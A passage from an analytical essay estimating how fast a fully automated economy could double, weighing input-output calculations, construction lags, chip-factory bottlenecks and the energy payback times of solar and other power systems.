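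Binder found 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades, and had a computer choose the cheapest method for each from the 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 tables. When he allowed only the most reliable comparisons, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours of electricity, and removed what human workers need, the rate was 1.12, a doubling in just over seven months. With all 97 products, better management and cheaper equipment all included, it rose to between 1.69 and 1.84, a doubling in under five months.

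The eight-month end of the four-to-eight-month range is therefore better supported than the four-month end. Doubling in about eight months takes a rate a little above 1, which relies on methods that factories once used to make nearly identical products. Doubling in about four months takes a rate near 2, which is slightly higher than any of these calculations gives and requires several uncertain gains to work together. Binder also did not recalculate how quickly the older methods would deplete natural resources.

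### A rougher estimate of about a year

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with a much shorter calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They made two estimates, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth, and the estimate uses this as the doubling time. Strictly, if factories reinvested continuously, growth would be 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and the doubling time would be 17 months.

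They then adjusted for what the ratio leaves out. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated factories could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They concluded that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

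Davidson and Hadshar thought five months was too short, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose owners normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, owners would have to recover the factory's cost in that year, and the part of each robot's price that covers the factory would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks rather than years would also be very expensive. Correcting for these costs lengthened the doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human planning and design shortened it to about a year. They gave this method less weight than the first.

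The first method covers only manufacturing, but factories depend on power stations, mines and railways, which would have to double as well. Binder's tables include these industries, which is the main reason to prefer his calculation. But the two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method, and Arnscheidt did much of the early work behind Binder's series. The agreement therefore shows only that the detailed tables and a simple ratio give similar answers.

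Epoch AI's research, reported in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, provides a somewhat more independent comparison. Epoch AI studied the supply chains for robot parts and used doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot. Binder's simulated economy settles into doubling its robots about once a year, which is within that range. This supports his figure for robots, but not for the power plants and steel mills that make up far more of the capital.

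Davidson and Hadshar also consider the effect of manufacturers gaining experience, which Binder's main calculation leaves out. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became half as expensive and the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three might take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into six years, so this pattern, like the power-law model, has to fail at some point. Still, it suggests that a one-year doubling time might soon get shorter if technology kept improving.

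### How well the premises hold up

The calculation requires robots that can do the physical work of mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation, but not robot doctors or babysitters. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some of those jobs already demand real-time control and an understanding of how objects move. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch.

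This is a good argument that machines under skilled control could do most industrial work, but weaker evidence that they could do it quickly. A robot repays its cost in six weeks only if it works at about human speed, almost without stopping. Companies have used remote manipulators mainly where people couldn't go, which suggests that the machines were too slow or expensive for other work. Binder's tenfold-cost test covers this problem too. A robot that does a tenth of the work has the same effect on growth as one that costs ten times as much, and in either case the economy would still double in one to two years.

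Another premise is that the next thousand factories would need the same inputs as the average factory today. New mines and oil wells would probably need more, because companies usually exploit the best deposits first, and Binder allows for this separately. In other industries, new plants would probably need less than today's average, because they tend to be better than old ones and costs usually fall as an industry grows. In the estimates that Davidson and Hadshar collected, production across the whole economy has to double about three times for costs to halve.

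The tables also measure goods in dollars rather than in physical units such as tonnes of steel. If every buyer pays the same price for a good, changing that price changes the entries in the tables but not the growth rate. In the two-good economy, growth is 0.77 per year whether a machine costs $1 or $1,000. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but the economy of 1950 was much more like the one he had measured than a robot economy would be.

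Dollar figures can still mislead when they combine different products or when the output and the capital are in different places, as the Irish result shows. In a table with one entry for "machinery", a farm plough and a precision lathe count as the same good. The machinery a robot economy needs might take much more capital to make than the average product in that category.

Dividing these broad industries more finely could reveal a serious bottleneck, but so far it has slightly raised the growth rate. The American rate with free labour is 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. When statisticians combine a product that needs a lot of capital with one that needs little, the model economy has to expand both, even if it uses only the second. With finer tables, it can expand the one it uses without the other.

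But the government reports capital holdings for only about 70 broad groups, not for each of the 398 industries, so Binder had to give every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output. The growth rate depends most on capital, and a group's average could greatly understate how much a very capital-intensive industry needs.

How much a hidden industry slows growth depends on its size. If 1% of the capital in the two-good economy turned out to cost ten times as much, the capital stock would rise from 300 to 327 machines' worth, and growth would fall by about 8%. A small industry could slow growth more than this only if its requirements were enormously underestimated, or if nobody could expand it quickly at any price. Some readers of Binder's essays suspect that advanced chip factories are such an industry.

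### Whether it would happen

The estimates are conditional on full automation. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that his analyses provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the von Neumann growth rate is a maximum, and a society with the technology to reach it could still ban the robots, consume most of what they made or build out slowly. Someone who gives full automation a 20% chance by 2050 should therefore give less than a 20% chance to an economy that doubles every year by this route.

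Binder accepts part of this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But this account of their reasons is too simple. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast little extra growth even under rapid AI progress. That scenario fell short of full automation, but they also cited slow adoption and long construction times.

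His calculation does counter a narrower objection, that machines can't make more machines fast enough for an economy to grow by 30% a year. With existing methods and no human workers to pay or wait for, they probably could. Stronger objections are that some necessary work will be hard to automate, or that people will choose slower growth.

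## Construction delays and the change-over from today's economy

An economy that can double every year may still need several years to reach that speed. The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that mix, with too many shops and restaurants and too few machine-tool makers. We therefore need to estimate how fast an automated economy would eventually grow and how long it would take to reach that rate, both of which are affected by construction delays.

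### How a delay slows growth

Suppose an economy reinvests everything it makes, and each unit of working capital produces a units of new capital a year. If new capital could start work at once, the stock K would grow at rate a. Now suppose there is a construction lag of T years. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of T years ago:

dK/dt = aK(t − T).

If K grows steadily at rate g, then T years ago it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

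g = a exp(−gT).

g appears on both sides of the equation because a delay reduces growth by a larger factor when growth is faster. If a is 0.8 per year, the economy would double every ten months without any delay. With a half-year delay, g is 0.59, since exp(−0.59 × 0.5) is 0.74 and 0.8 times 0.74 is 0.59. The economy then doubles every 14 months. With a two-year delay, g is 0.38 and doubling takes 22 months.

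The next table shows what happens if the machines get better, so that a given stock of capital produces more new capital each year.

| Growth rate without delay, a | With a half-year lag | With a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (10 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.38 (22 months) |
| 1.6 (5 months) | 0.98 (8 months) | 0.54 (15 months) |
| 8 (1 month) | 2.40 (3 months) | 1.03 (8 months) |

With a two-year construction lag, making the machines ten times as productive raises growth only 2.7-fold. Work on the factories opening today began two years ago, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then compared with now. At a growth rate of 1.03 per year, it was an eighth of its present size, so most of the benefit of the better machines is tied up in unfinished buildings.

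A 1% improvement in the machines, measured by a, raises the growth rate g by 1/(1 + gT) percent, where T is the lag. If the lag equals the doubling time, the increase is 0.59%. If the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times, shortening it by 1% raises growth more than improving the machines by 1%.

The lag T is shorter than the construction period because it is an average over everything that goes into a project. The concrete in a factory's foundations sits unused for the whole project, but the last machines are installed just before opening. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore puts the lag at about half the construction time, or about one year for a factory that takes two years to build.

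For simplicity, it divides capital into buildings and equipment, each with its own lag. With plants running round the clock and no lags, growth is 0.79 per year. A lag of six months for buildings alone lowers growth to 0.68, a lag of one year to 0.60, and a lag of two years to 0.49. Even with the two-year lag, which would mean buildings take about four years to finish, the economy doubles every 17 months.

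Builders would also have much stronger reasons to hurry than they do now. At 5% interest, a two-year delay adds about 10% to a project's cost. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same resources could have multiplied nearly fivefold in that time.

### Starting from today's industries

Binder modelled the change-over for the United States. In his simplest version, investors divert part of the ordinary economy's output into an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they put in S a year and the sector grows at rate g, its capital after t years is

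K = (S/g)(exp(gt) − 1).

Exponential growth soon matters much more than S. Cutting S tenfold delays reaching any given size by at most 2.3/g years, or 3.3 years if g is 0.7. Total output would double in about five years if investors diverted 13% of GDP, roughly what the country now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they diverted only 0.1%.

The fuller version covers 71 industries, because finding the best path for all 398 would take too much computing. At each moment a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new capacity to build. Household consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today, and all remaining output can go into growth.

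Whether a planner wants more electricity or more shoes in ten years, the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep it for most of the period, and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because a driver on a long journey similarly gets on the motorway early and leaves it near the destination.

Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries. The table gives the years until their output reaches two, four and eight times its present level, assuming no construction lags.

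| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing cost money, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing cost money, plants run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first doubling takes two to three times as long as the eventual doubling time. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly full speed.

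Machinery and metals double within months, much faster than electricity. Both industries are far smaller today than fast growth would require. Basic metals would have to rise from 0.6% of output to nearly 7%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An industry that small can double by taking a modest amount of steel, electronics and building work from the rest of the economy. Electricity is already a large industry, so the rest of the economy has less to spare relative to its size. It is also expensive to expand, since today's generating system has about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and it has to keep supplying homes and offices while it grows.

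Tearing down buildings and equipment the economy no longer needs, and reusing the parts, would hardly speed up the change-over. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. When Binder let the planner demolish and reuse some of it, the first doubling of utilities came a few months sooner at most, even if an unrealistically large share of the value survived. People are still using most of these buildings, and a block of flats contains little that would be useful in a steel mill. Putting off purchases of cars and refrigerators helps even less, because durable goods are under 2% of consumption.

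Construction lags and consumption lengthen the change-over. The table below shows how many years utilities need for a first doubling and then a second, with plants running round the clock.

| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| Up to 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

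Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed things up, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Binder estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years overall. His later article estimates about four years for electricity, and another two for the second doubling.

These figures are optimistic in some ways. The model assumes a single planner with perfect foresight, who never builds the wrong factory, whereas real investors would bid against each other for the same machine tools, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. The round-the-clock results also depend on running extra shifts from the start, when there would be few robots to staff them. The figures may also be pessimistic, because the model starts from today's American economy, and industry will probably have moved some way towards robots, chips and power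 plants before full automation arrives. I would not put much weight on the difference between four years and six, but a first doubling within a year looks infeasible with present methods.

A doubling in four years is growth of 19% a year, and a doubling in the next two is growth of 41%. Measured by electricity, an economy on this path would therefore pass the 30% threshold only during its second doubling. If Christiano's test used electricity instead of GDP, this would also count as a slow takeoff, because a four-year doubling would come before any one-year doubling.

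### Real construction times

The usual example of fast construction is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* says took 168 days. Tesla itself reported ten months in total, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019). Most factories take one to two years. Halving these times gives a lag of about five months for a plant like Tesla's, using the ten-month figure, and six to twelve months for an ordinary one. The half-year column in the last table therefore describes an economy in which nearly every builder works about as fast as the best do now, while the one-year column is closer to normal practice.

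Tesla could also buy steel, cement and machine tools from suppliers with spare capacity. A whole economy would lack this advantage, because if every industry is trying to double, its suppliers have to expand too.

Power stations take longer to build than the fastest factories. Some solar projects in Virginia go from land-use approval to operation in 18 to 24 months, according to Exponential View's *Ten things I’m thinking about AI* (2025). Nuclear reactors have usually taken more than five years. Permits and grid connections cause some of the delay in many power projects, but a reactor is slow to build even after the paperwork is done. An economy that relied on nuclear power would therefore have a much longer lag in the power industry, which is already the slowest to double.

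Waiting lists can make construction look slower than it is. A buyer may wait years for a large power transformer, although making one takes about three months. Binder counts only the three months, which is right for an economy growing steadily, where transformer makers expand along with everyone else. During the change-over, the queue still delays construction until somebody builds more transformer factories.

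Money could shorten some of these queues. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts gas-turbine makers' combined capital spending at about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, the extra money would cover 20 years of that spending. They could afford to, since power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre. Vaughan reports in *The AI Boom Is Now an Energy Boom* that manufacturers of power equipment are already expanding because of the orders they have received. This makes a long turbine shortage less likely, but it doesn't show how quickly the makers could add foundries and train workers or automate their work.

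Robot production would also have to grow enormously. In Binder's model, with plants running round the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Epoch AI thinks factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 20,000, so the total for the year may be near 50,000. To reach Epoch AI's range by 2030, production would have to double every six or seven months for four years. Shipments have recently been growing about that fast, though from almost nothing. If production doubled every 10 to 16 months, as it has for more mature kinds of robot, it would reach 0.4 to 1.4 million a year by 2030. The world's total number of robots has grown much more slowly, and Forethought estimates that its most recent doubling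 took six years.

A slow start in robotics would delay the change-over but have little effect on the eventual growth rate, because robots are a small part of a fast-growing economy's capital. The same claim about computer chips is more contentious.

### Whether chip factories would be the slowest step

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that automation would barely speed up the industry. The engineer estimates that capacity for the most advanced chips would grow by 17% or 18% a year over the next two to three years if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were also available, compared with 14% otherwise.

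Part of the reason is the factories, which cost $10–25 billion each and take two to four years to build. They also depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. It produces about 65 a year, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation.

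Once a factory is built, engineers still have to get it to make chips that work. Production involves thousands of steps, and a small change in one can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers run silicon wafers through the whole process, look for the causes of defects, adjust the settings and try again. AI could speed up the analysis, but a single run can take months, and for the most advanced chips it has usually taken one to two years to get defects low enough. Robots would help little, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repair.

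This argument is persuasive for the next two or three years, when few factories started today would be open anyway, but it has much less bearing on growth after that. The engineer also admits that the size of the speed-up is a guess.

Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, answered a reader who had a similar worry. He said that chips are a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once.

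The arithmetic supports him on the eventual growth rate. Suppose chip factories hold 1% of all capital, the economy grows at 0.6 per year, and the factories have an average lag of two years. To have enough finished factories, the economy must commit exp(0.6 × 2), or 3.3, times as much capital to them as it would without the lag. Their share rises from 1% to a little over 3%, and growth falls by only about 2%.

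The reply is weaker for the change-over. Starting a hundred factories at once doesn't make the first one open any sooner, and some of the delays come one after another. ASML's suppliers have to expand before ASML can make many more machines, and chip companies can't equip new factories until they have those machines. Construction takes two to four years and learning takes another one to two, for a total of three to six years even without a delay for ASML. That is about as long as the first doubling of electricity, or possibly longer. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't looked into chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

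Chips could therefore be the slowest part of the change-over but hardly affect the growth rate that follows. The effect of a shortage depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight chips replaces about 130 people. At that rate, replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would take about ten million chips, or ten billion if each worker required a thousand times as many.

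Better software could lower that number while the factories were being built. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months. Improvements to chip designs take many months to reach customers, and new factories take years to build. So software can be improved many times before a new factory makes its first chip.

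Recent figures on chip production support the engineer, at least in the short run. Demand from AI has raised prices sharply, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the chip market is growing by only 11% in constant dollars and that growth in chip-making equipment is low. At that rate, the chip market would take more than six years to double. Bisnow reports that new chip factories have also suffered worse delays than data centres, which are outbidding them for materials, electricity and labour.

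AI computing capacity has grown far faster than 11% a year, presumably because manufacturers have improved their designs and shifted more of their production to AI chips. That shift can't continue indefinitely. Longport reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the limit after 2028 may be ASML's output of fewer than 100 EUV machines a year.

The Samsung engineer lists several developments that would count against the essay's conclusion. The most useful is a rise in ASML's output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. That would be a doubling every 15 months, close to the pace Binder calculates for a whole automated economy, and anyone could check it from the company's sales. Simulations good enough to replace trial runs of wafers, or a way of printing chips without EUV machines, would each remove a bottleneck. Concrete that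 hardened in hours would matter less because curing takes about a month of a project that lasts years.

Statisticians or researchers could also separate advanced chip factories and their equipment suppliers from the rest of the electronics industry in economic accounts, and give them their own capital requirements and construction times. Binder's model could then show directly whether these factories and suppliers delay the first doubling.

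## Energy payback and the shortest possible doubling time

In Binder's model of the changeover, electricity is the slowest of the important industries to double. Energy would keep limiting growth afterwards, because mines, smelters, building sites and the factories that make power equipment all use it. If power plants take years to produce as much energy as went into building them, the economy can't double quickly, however cheap its robots are.

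### How payback time limits growth

The energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as its builders used to make it. Call it τ, measured in years. Capacity that delivers one extra unit of energy a year then costs τ units of energy to build. If an economy's energy system delivers P units a year, and every unit goes into expanding the system,

τ dP/dt = P.

The solution is exponential growth at a rate of 1/τ. Any energy that goes to other uses makes growth slower, so in general

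g ≤ 1/τ.

For example, if an economy runs on solar panels with an energy payback time of one year, its continuous growth rate can't exceed 1 per year, and its doubling time is at least 0.693 years, or a little over eight months. The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because panels can supply energy for making new panels before they have generated as much energy as it took to make them. Energy from a panel's first month goes into new panels, which soon supply energy for more.

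The next table gives the longest payback time that each doubling time allows. The last column is for an economy that uses half its energy for other things, such as heating homes.

| Doubling time | Longest payback time | If half the energy goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years (30% a year) | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 17 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 44 days | 22 days |
| 2 weeks | 20 days | 10 days |

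The bound ignores every requirement except energy, so actual growth is slower. In the two-good economy described earlier, each unit of yearly energy output needs 1.5 machines. Making those machines takes 0.65 units of energy, including what both industries use up in the process. The payback time is therefore 0.65 years, and the economy could grow at 1.53 per year if energy were the only limit. It grows at only 0.77 per year because the machine industry needs new machines too.

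### What present power sources allow

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates a payback time for every industry, not only for energy. The steel industry's payback time, for example, is how long its mills take to produce the steel needed to replace them, including the steel that suppliers use. He again assumes that robots do the work and plants run round the clock, and he leaves out capital that only human workers need.

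| | Today's energy sources | Electrified, with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Payback time, electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback time, machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Fastest growth of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |

With today's energy sources, mostly fossil fuels, no industry comes close to limiting growth by itself. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, about 40 days, which would permit growth of 9 per year. The whole economy could grow at only 1.15 per year because each industry must supply the others as well as itself. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy can double only every 17 months, which is still much faster than growth of 30% a year. Binder thinks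 fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out.

Life-cycle studies provide a separate check on these figures because they trace physical inputs instead of dollars. In *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024) found that the energy payback time of American solar farms ranges from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 years in Seattle. Their benchmark farm, in Kansas, takes 0.6 years. This figure can't be compared directly with Binder's 1.57 years because the two calculations count energy differently.

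Smith and colleagues count primary energy, the energy in a fuel before it is burned. Power stations lose about two-thirds of it, mostly as waste heat, so each unit of electricity from a solar farm counts as roughly three units of primary energy. It counts as only one unit of delivered energy, which is the energy that reaches customers. In Kansas, about 32% of the primary energy that goes into electricity reaches customers. If the farm's output counts as delivered electricity while its inputs still count as primary energy, the payback time rises from 0.6 years to 0.6/0.32, or 1.9 years.

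For an economy that runs entirely on solar power, the correct figure should lie between 0.6 and 1.9 years, because real panel factories use both electricity and heat from fuel. If they used only electricity, the primary method would multiply inputs and outputs by the same factor, and 0.6 years would be correct. The figure would be 1.9 years if they used only heat from fuel and electricity had to replace that heat unit for unit. Binder's figure is between the two, closer to 1.9 years.

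Studies of rooftop panels in Europe give similar results. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives a payback time of 1.2 years for silicon panels and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride, a thinner material. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) gives 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 in the south.

Frischknecht counts only non-renewable energy, which would be misleading in a solar economy. As panel factories switched to solar power, the payback time measured this way would fall towards zero, even if each panel took as much energy to make as before. Studies of this kind also tend to leave out equipment that an all-solar economy would need. For example, *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) lists panels, cables, mountings and inverters, but not batteries for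 the night or long-distance power lines.

Wind turbines have a similarly short energy payback time. Vestas' *Life Cycle Assessment of electricity production* gives six months for an onshore wind farm, and Evwind's *Life cycle analysis of a wind turbine* reports 13 months for a much larger Vestas turbine. Vestas makes the turbines, so it has an interest in low figures. Binder sets wind aside because there isn't enough of it to power a much larger economy, but that limits the number of doublings without slowing the first few.

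Binder finds that published estimates of energy payback time for present-day sources are generally around a year. For nuclear power, construction time matters more. Suppose a reactor took five years to build, used energy at a steady rate during construction, and then repaid that energy in one year. Growth could then be no faster than 0.36 per year, a doubling every 23 months, compared with every eight months if construction took no time.

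### The minimum energy for making materials

The energy needed to build a power system depends on how much material it contains and how much energy each kilogram takes to make. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bonded to oxygen, and separating them takes at least a certain amount of energy, however good the furnace is. Chemists calculate this minimum from the difference in Gibbs free energy between the finished material and its natural ingredients. Gibbs free energy is a measure of the useful work a substance can provide.

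| Material | Energy used today, megajoules per kg | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

The minimum energy needed to produce copper is negative because the usual ores contain sulfur, and oxidising the sulfur releases more energy than extracting the metal requires. Copper still takes a lot of energy in practice, mainly because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

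Bulk metal production has less room for improvement than the table suggests, because the figures for today's processes count the fuel burned to generate electricity rather than the electricity itself. When electricity is counted directly, the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more elaborate equipment, which itself takes energy to build.

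Using less material would save much more. According to Philipps and Warmuth, a typical solar module weighs 11.6 kg per square metre, of which two-thirds is glass and less than 3% is silicon. Most of that weight protects the cells for decades. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel could be useful even if it lasted only a year.

### A solar power system that pays back in ten days

Binder used this idea to design a complete solar power system, with help from the AI model Claude. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as a normal module. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains a tandem cell, which has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one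 near-infrared.

Binder assumes the panel converts 25% of sunlight into electricity. In a sunny place, it would average 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Making the film alone takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which the panel would generate in about 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the film does. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise its voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to factories. Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. These turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy they take in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

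The next table breaks down the payback time for a system with storage that sends power 1,000 km.

| Component | Payback time with today's processes | At the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole system | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The system with storage would have an energy payback time of 4.3 days if factories stood next to the panels, and 28 days if the power had to travel 3,000 km. Batteries save energy on long routes because a line without them has to carry the midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much conductor.

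Binder counts input electricity as primary energy but output as delivered electricity. As with the solar farm in Kansas, this makes the payback time look longer than it would be in an all-electric economy. The ten-day figure is therefore based on a somewhat conservative estimate of the energy needed for the materials, but it assumes that such a light system would work.

### From payback time to doubling time

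A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power system to double in about a week if nothing else were needed. But the materials take time to process before the system produces any power, and factories also take energy to build.

Factories add little to the energy cost of a product in an economy that grows slowly. A smelter that runs for thirty years spreads the energy of its own construction over thirty years of metal. When the economy grows at rate g, however, its capital has an average age of only 1/g, so each factory has had little time to spread its cost. Binder adds up this effect for 36 manufacturing processes. With time measured in days, the payback time becomes

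τ = 10.4 + 154g.

Combining this with the fastest growth the bound permits, g = 1/τ, gives

10.4g + 154g² = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year. At that rate, the factories raise the effective energy payback time from 10.4 to nearly 19 days. Smelting aluminium for power lines accounts for almost a third of the extra energy.

| Costs included | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
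|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Power system and factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Power system and factories, with delays | 16 | 16 days |

Sixteen days is at the slow end of the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson extrapolated from earlier changes of growth mode. The match is probably a coincidence, since Hanson used three historical ratios and Binder used the masses of cables and smelters. Still, it means energy payback doesn't rule out doubling times as short as 2.3 weeks, the slow end of Hanson's range.

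Transporting materials would take time too. Binder tested delays of up to 12 days at every stage between the mine and the finished system. Across his four designs, with and without storage or long-distance lines, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month. When he ignored delays but assumed factories that need as much capital as today's, instead of his lightweight ones, the power system doubled in 32 days.

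### What nobody has demonstrated

The panels are the most obviously untested part. Binder cites a laboratory record of 28% efficiency for tandem cells with two perovskite layers. Manufacturers don't yet make these cells at scale, and nobody has shown that a version protected by thin plastic would survive a year outdoors. The film also needs a moisture barrier, which Binder assumes factories could apply faster than makers of flexible electronics now do.

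Still, if the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, the payback time would rise only from 10 days to 26. Early panel failures would matter even less while growth was fast, because in a system that doubled every 16 days, only about 7% of the panels would be more than two months old.

The batteries rely on a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, which is much less than a year (8,760 hours). The lack of longer tests is a smaller risk, because Binder estimates that a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

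Binder's factories are a bigger concern. Claude estimated how light each plant could be and how long it would take to build. Most would go from raw materials to full operation in two or three weeks, and an aluminium smelter would take up to five. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. If all the plants in Binder's formula took that long, and the energy needed to build them were used evenly over that time, the doubling time would be about 45 days. If they were also as capital-intensive as today's factories, it would be roughly two and a half months.

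I therefore think energy supply could support doubling times of a few months on much weaker assumptions than two weeks would require. Even a few months depends on something like Binder's lightweight panels, since today's panels allow a doubling time of about a year at best.

### Comparisons with experience curves and living things

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar conclusion by different routes in Forethought's research note, suggesting that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. They first extrapolate from how costs fall as production grows. They estimate that Earth has enough sunlight to run about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings in the number of robots, a one-year doubling time would shrink to a few days by the time the number of robots reached that limit. It would shrink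 to a few hours if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and to less than a second if it doubled after every one.

The last result shows that the method breaks down somewhere, since no factory can build a robot in under a second. Even the middle result, about nine hours, would require an energy system that produced as much energy in 13 hours as it took to build. Binder's design gets below 13 hours only if it has no batteries or long-distance lines and every material is made with the least energy thermodynamics allows. Even then, processing delays would keep the doubling time close to a day.

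The record for solar panels suggests slower progress in energy. Philipps and Warmuth report that the payback time of silicon rooftop systems fell by 12.8% each time cumulative production doubled, so halving it took about five doublings. Module prices fell roughly twice as fast, by 25.7% per doubling. Solar panels now supply an average of about 0.3 trillion watts, and reaching the 10,000 trillion watts in Forethought's calculation would take about 15 more doublings. At the same rate of improvement, that would cut a one-year payback time to about 47 days and permit doubling in about a month. A redesign like Binder's could beat that trend, because manufacturers have aimed for cheap panels that last for decades, not for quick energy payback.

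Davidson and Hadshar also consider how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar prefer examples with brains because these animals can carry out complicated behaviour, as machines that build an economy would have to. The examples show that complex things can physically copy themselves quickly. They don't rule out faster copying, though the note uses them as an upper bound on speed.

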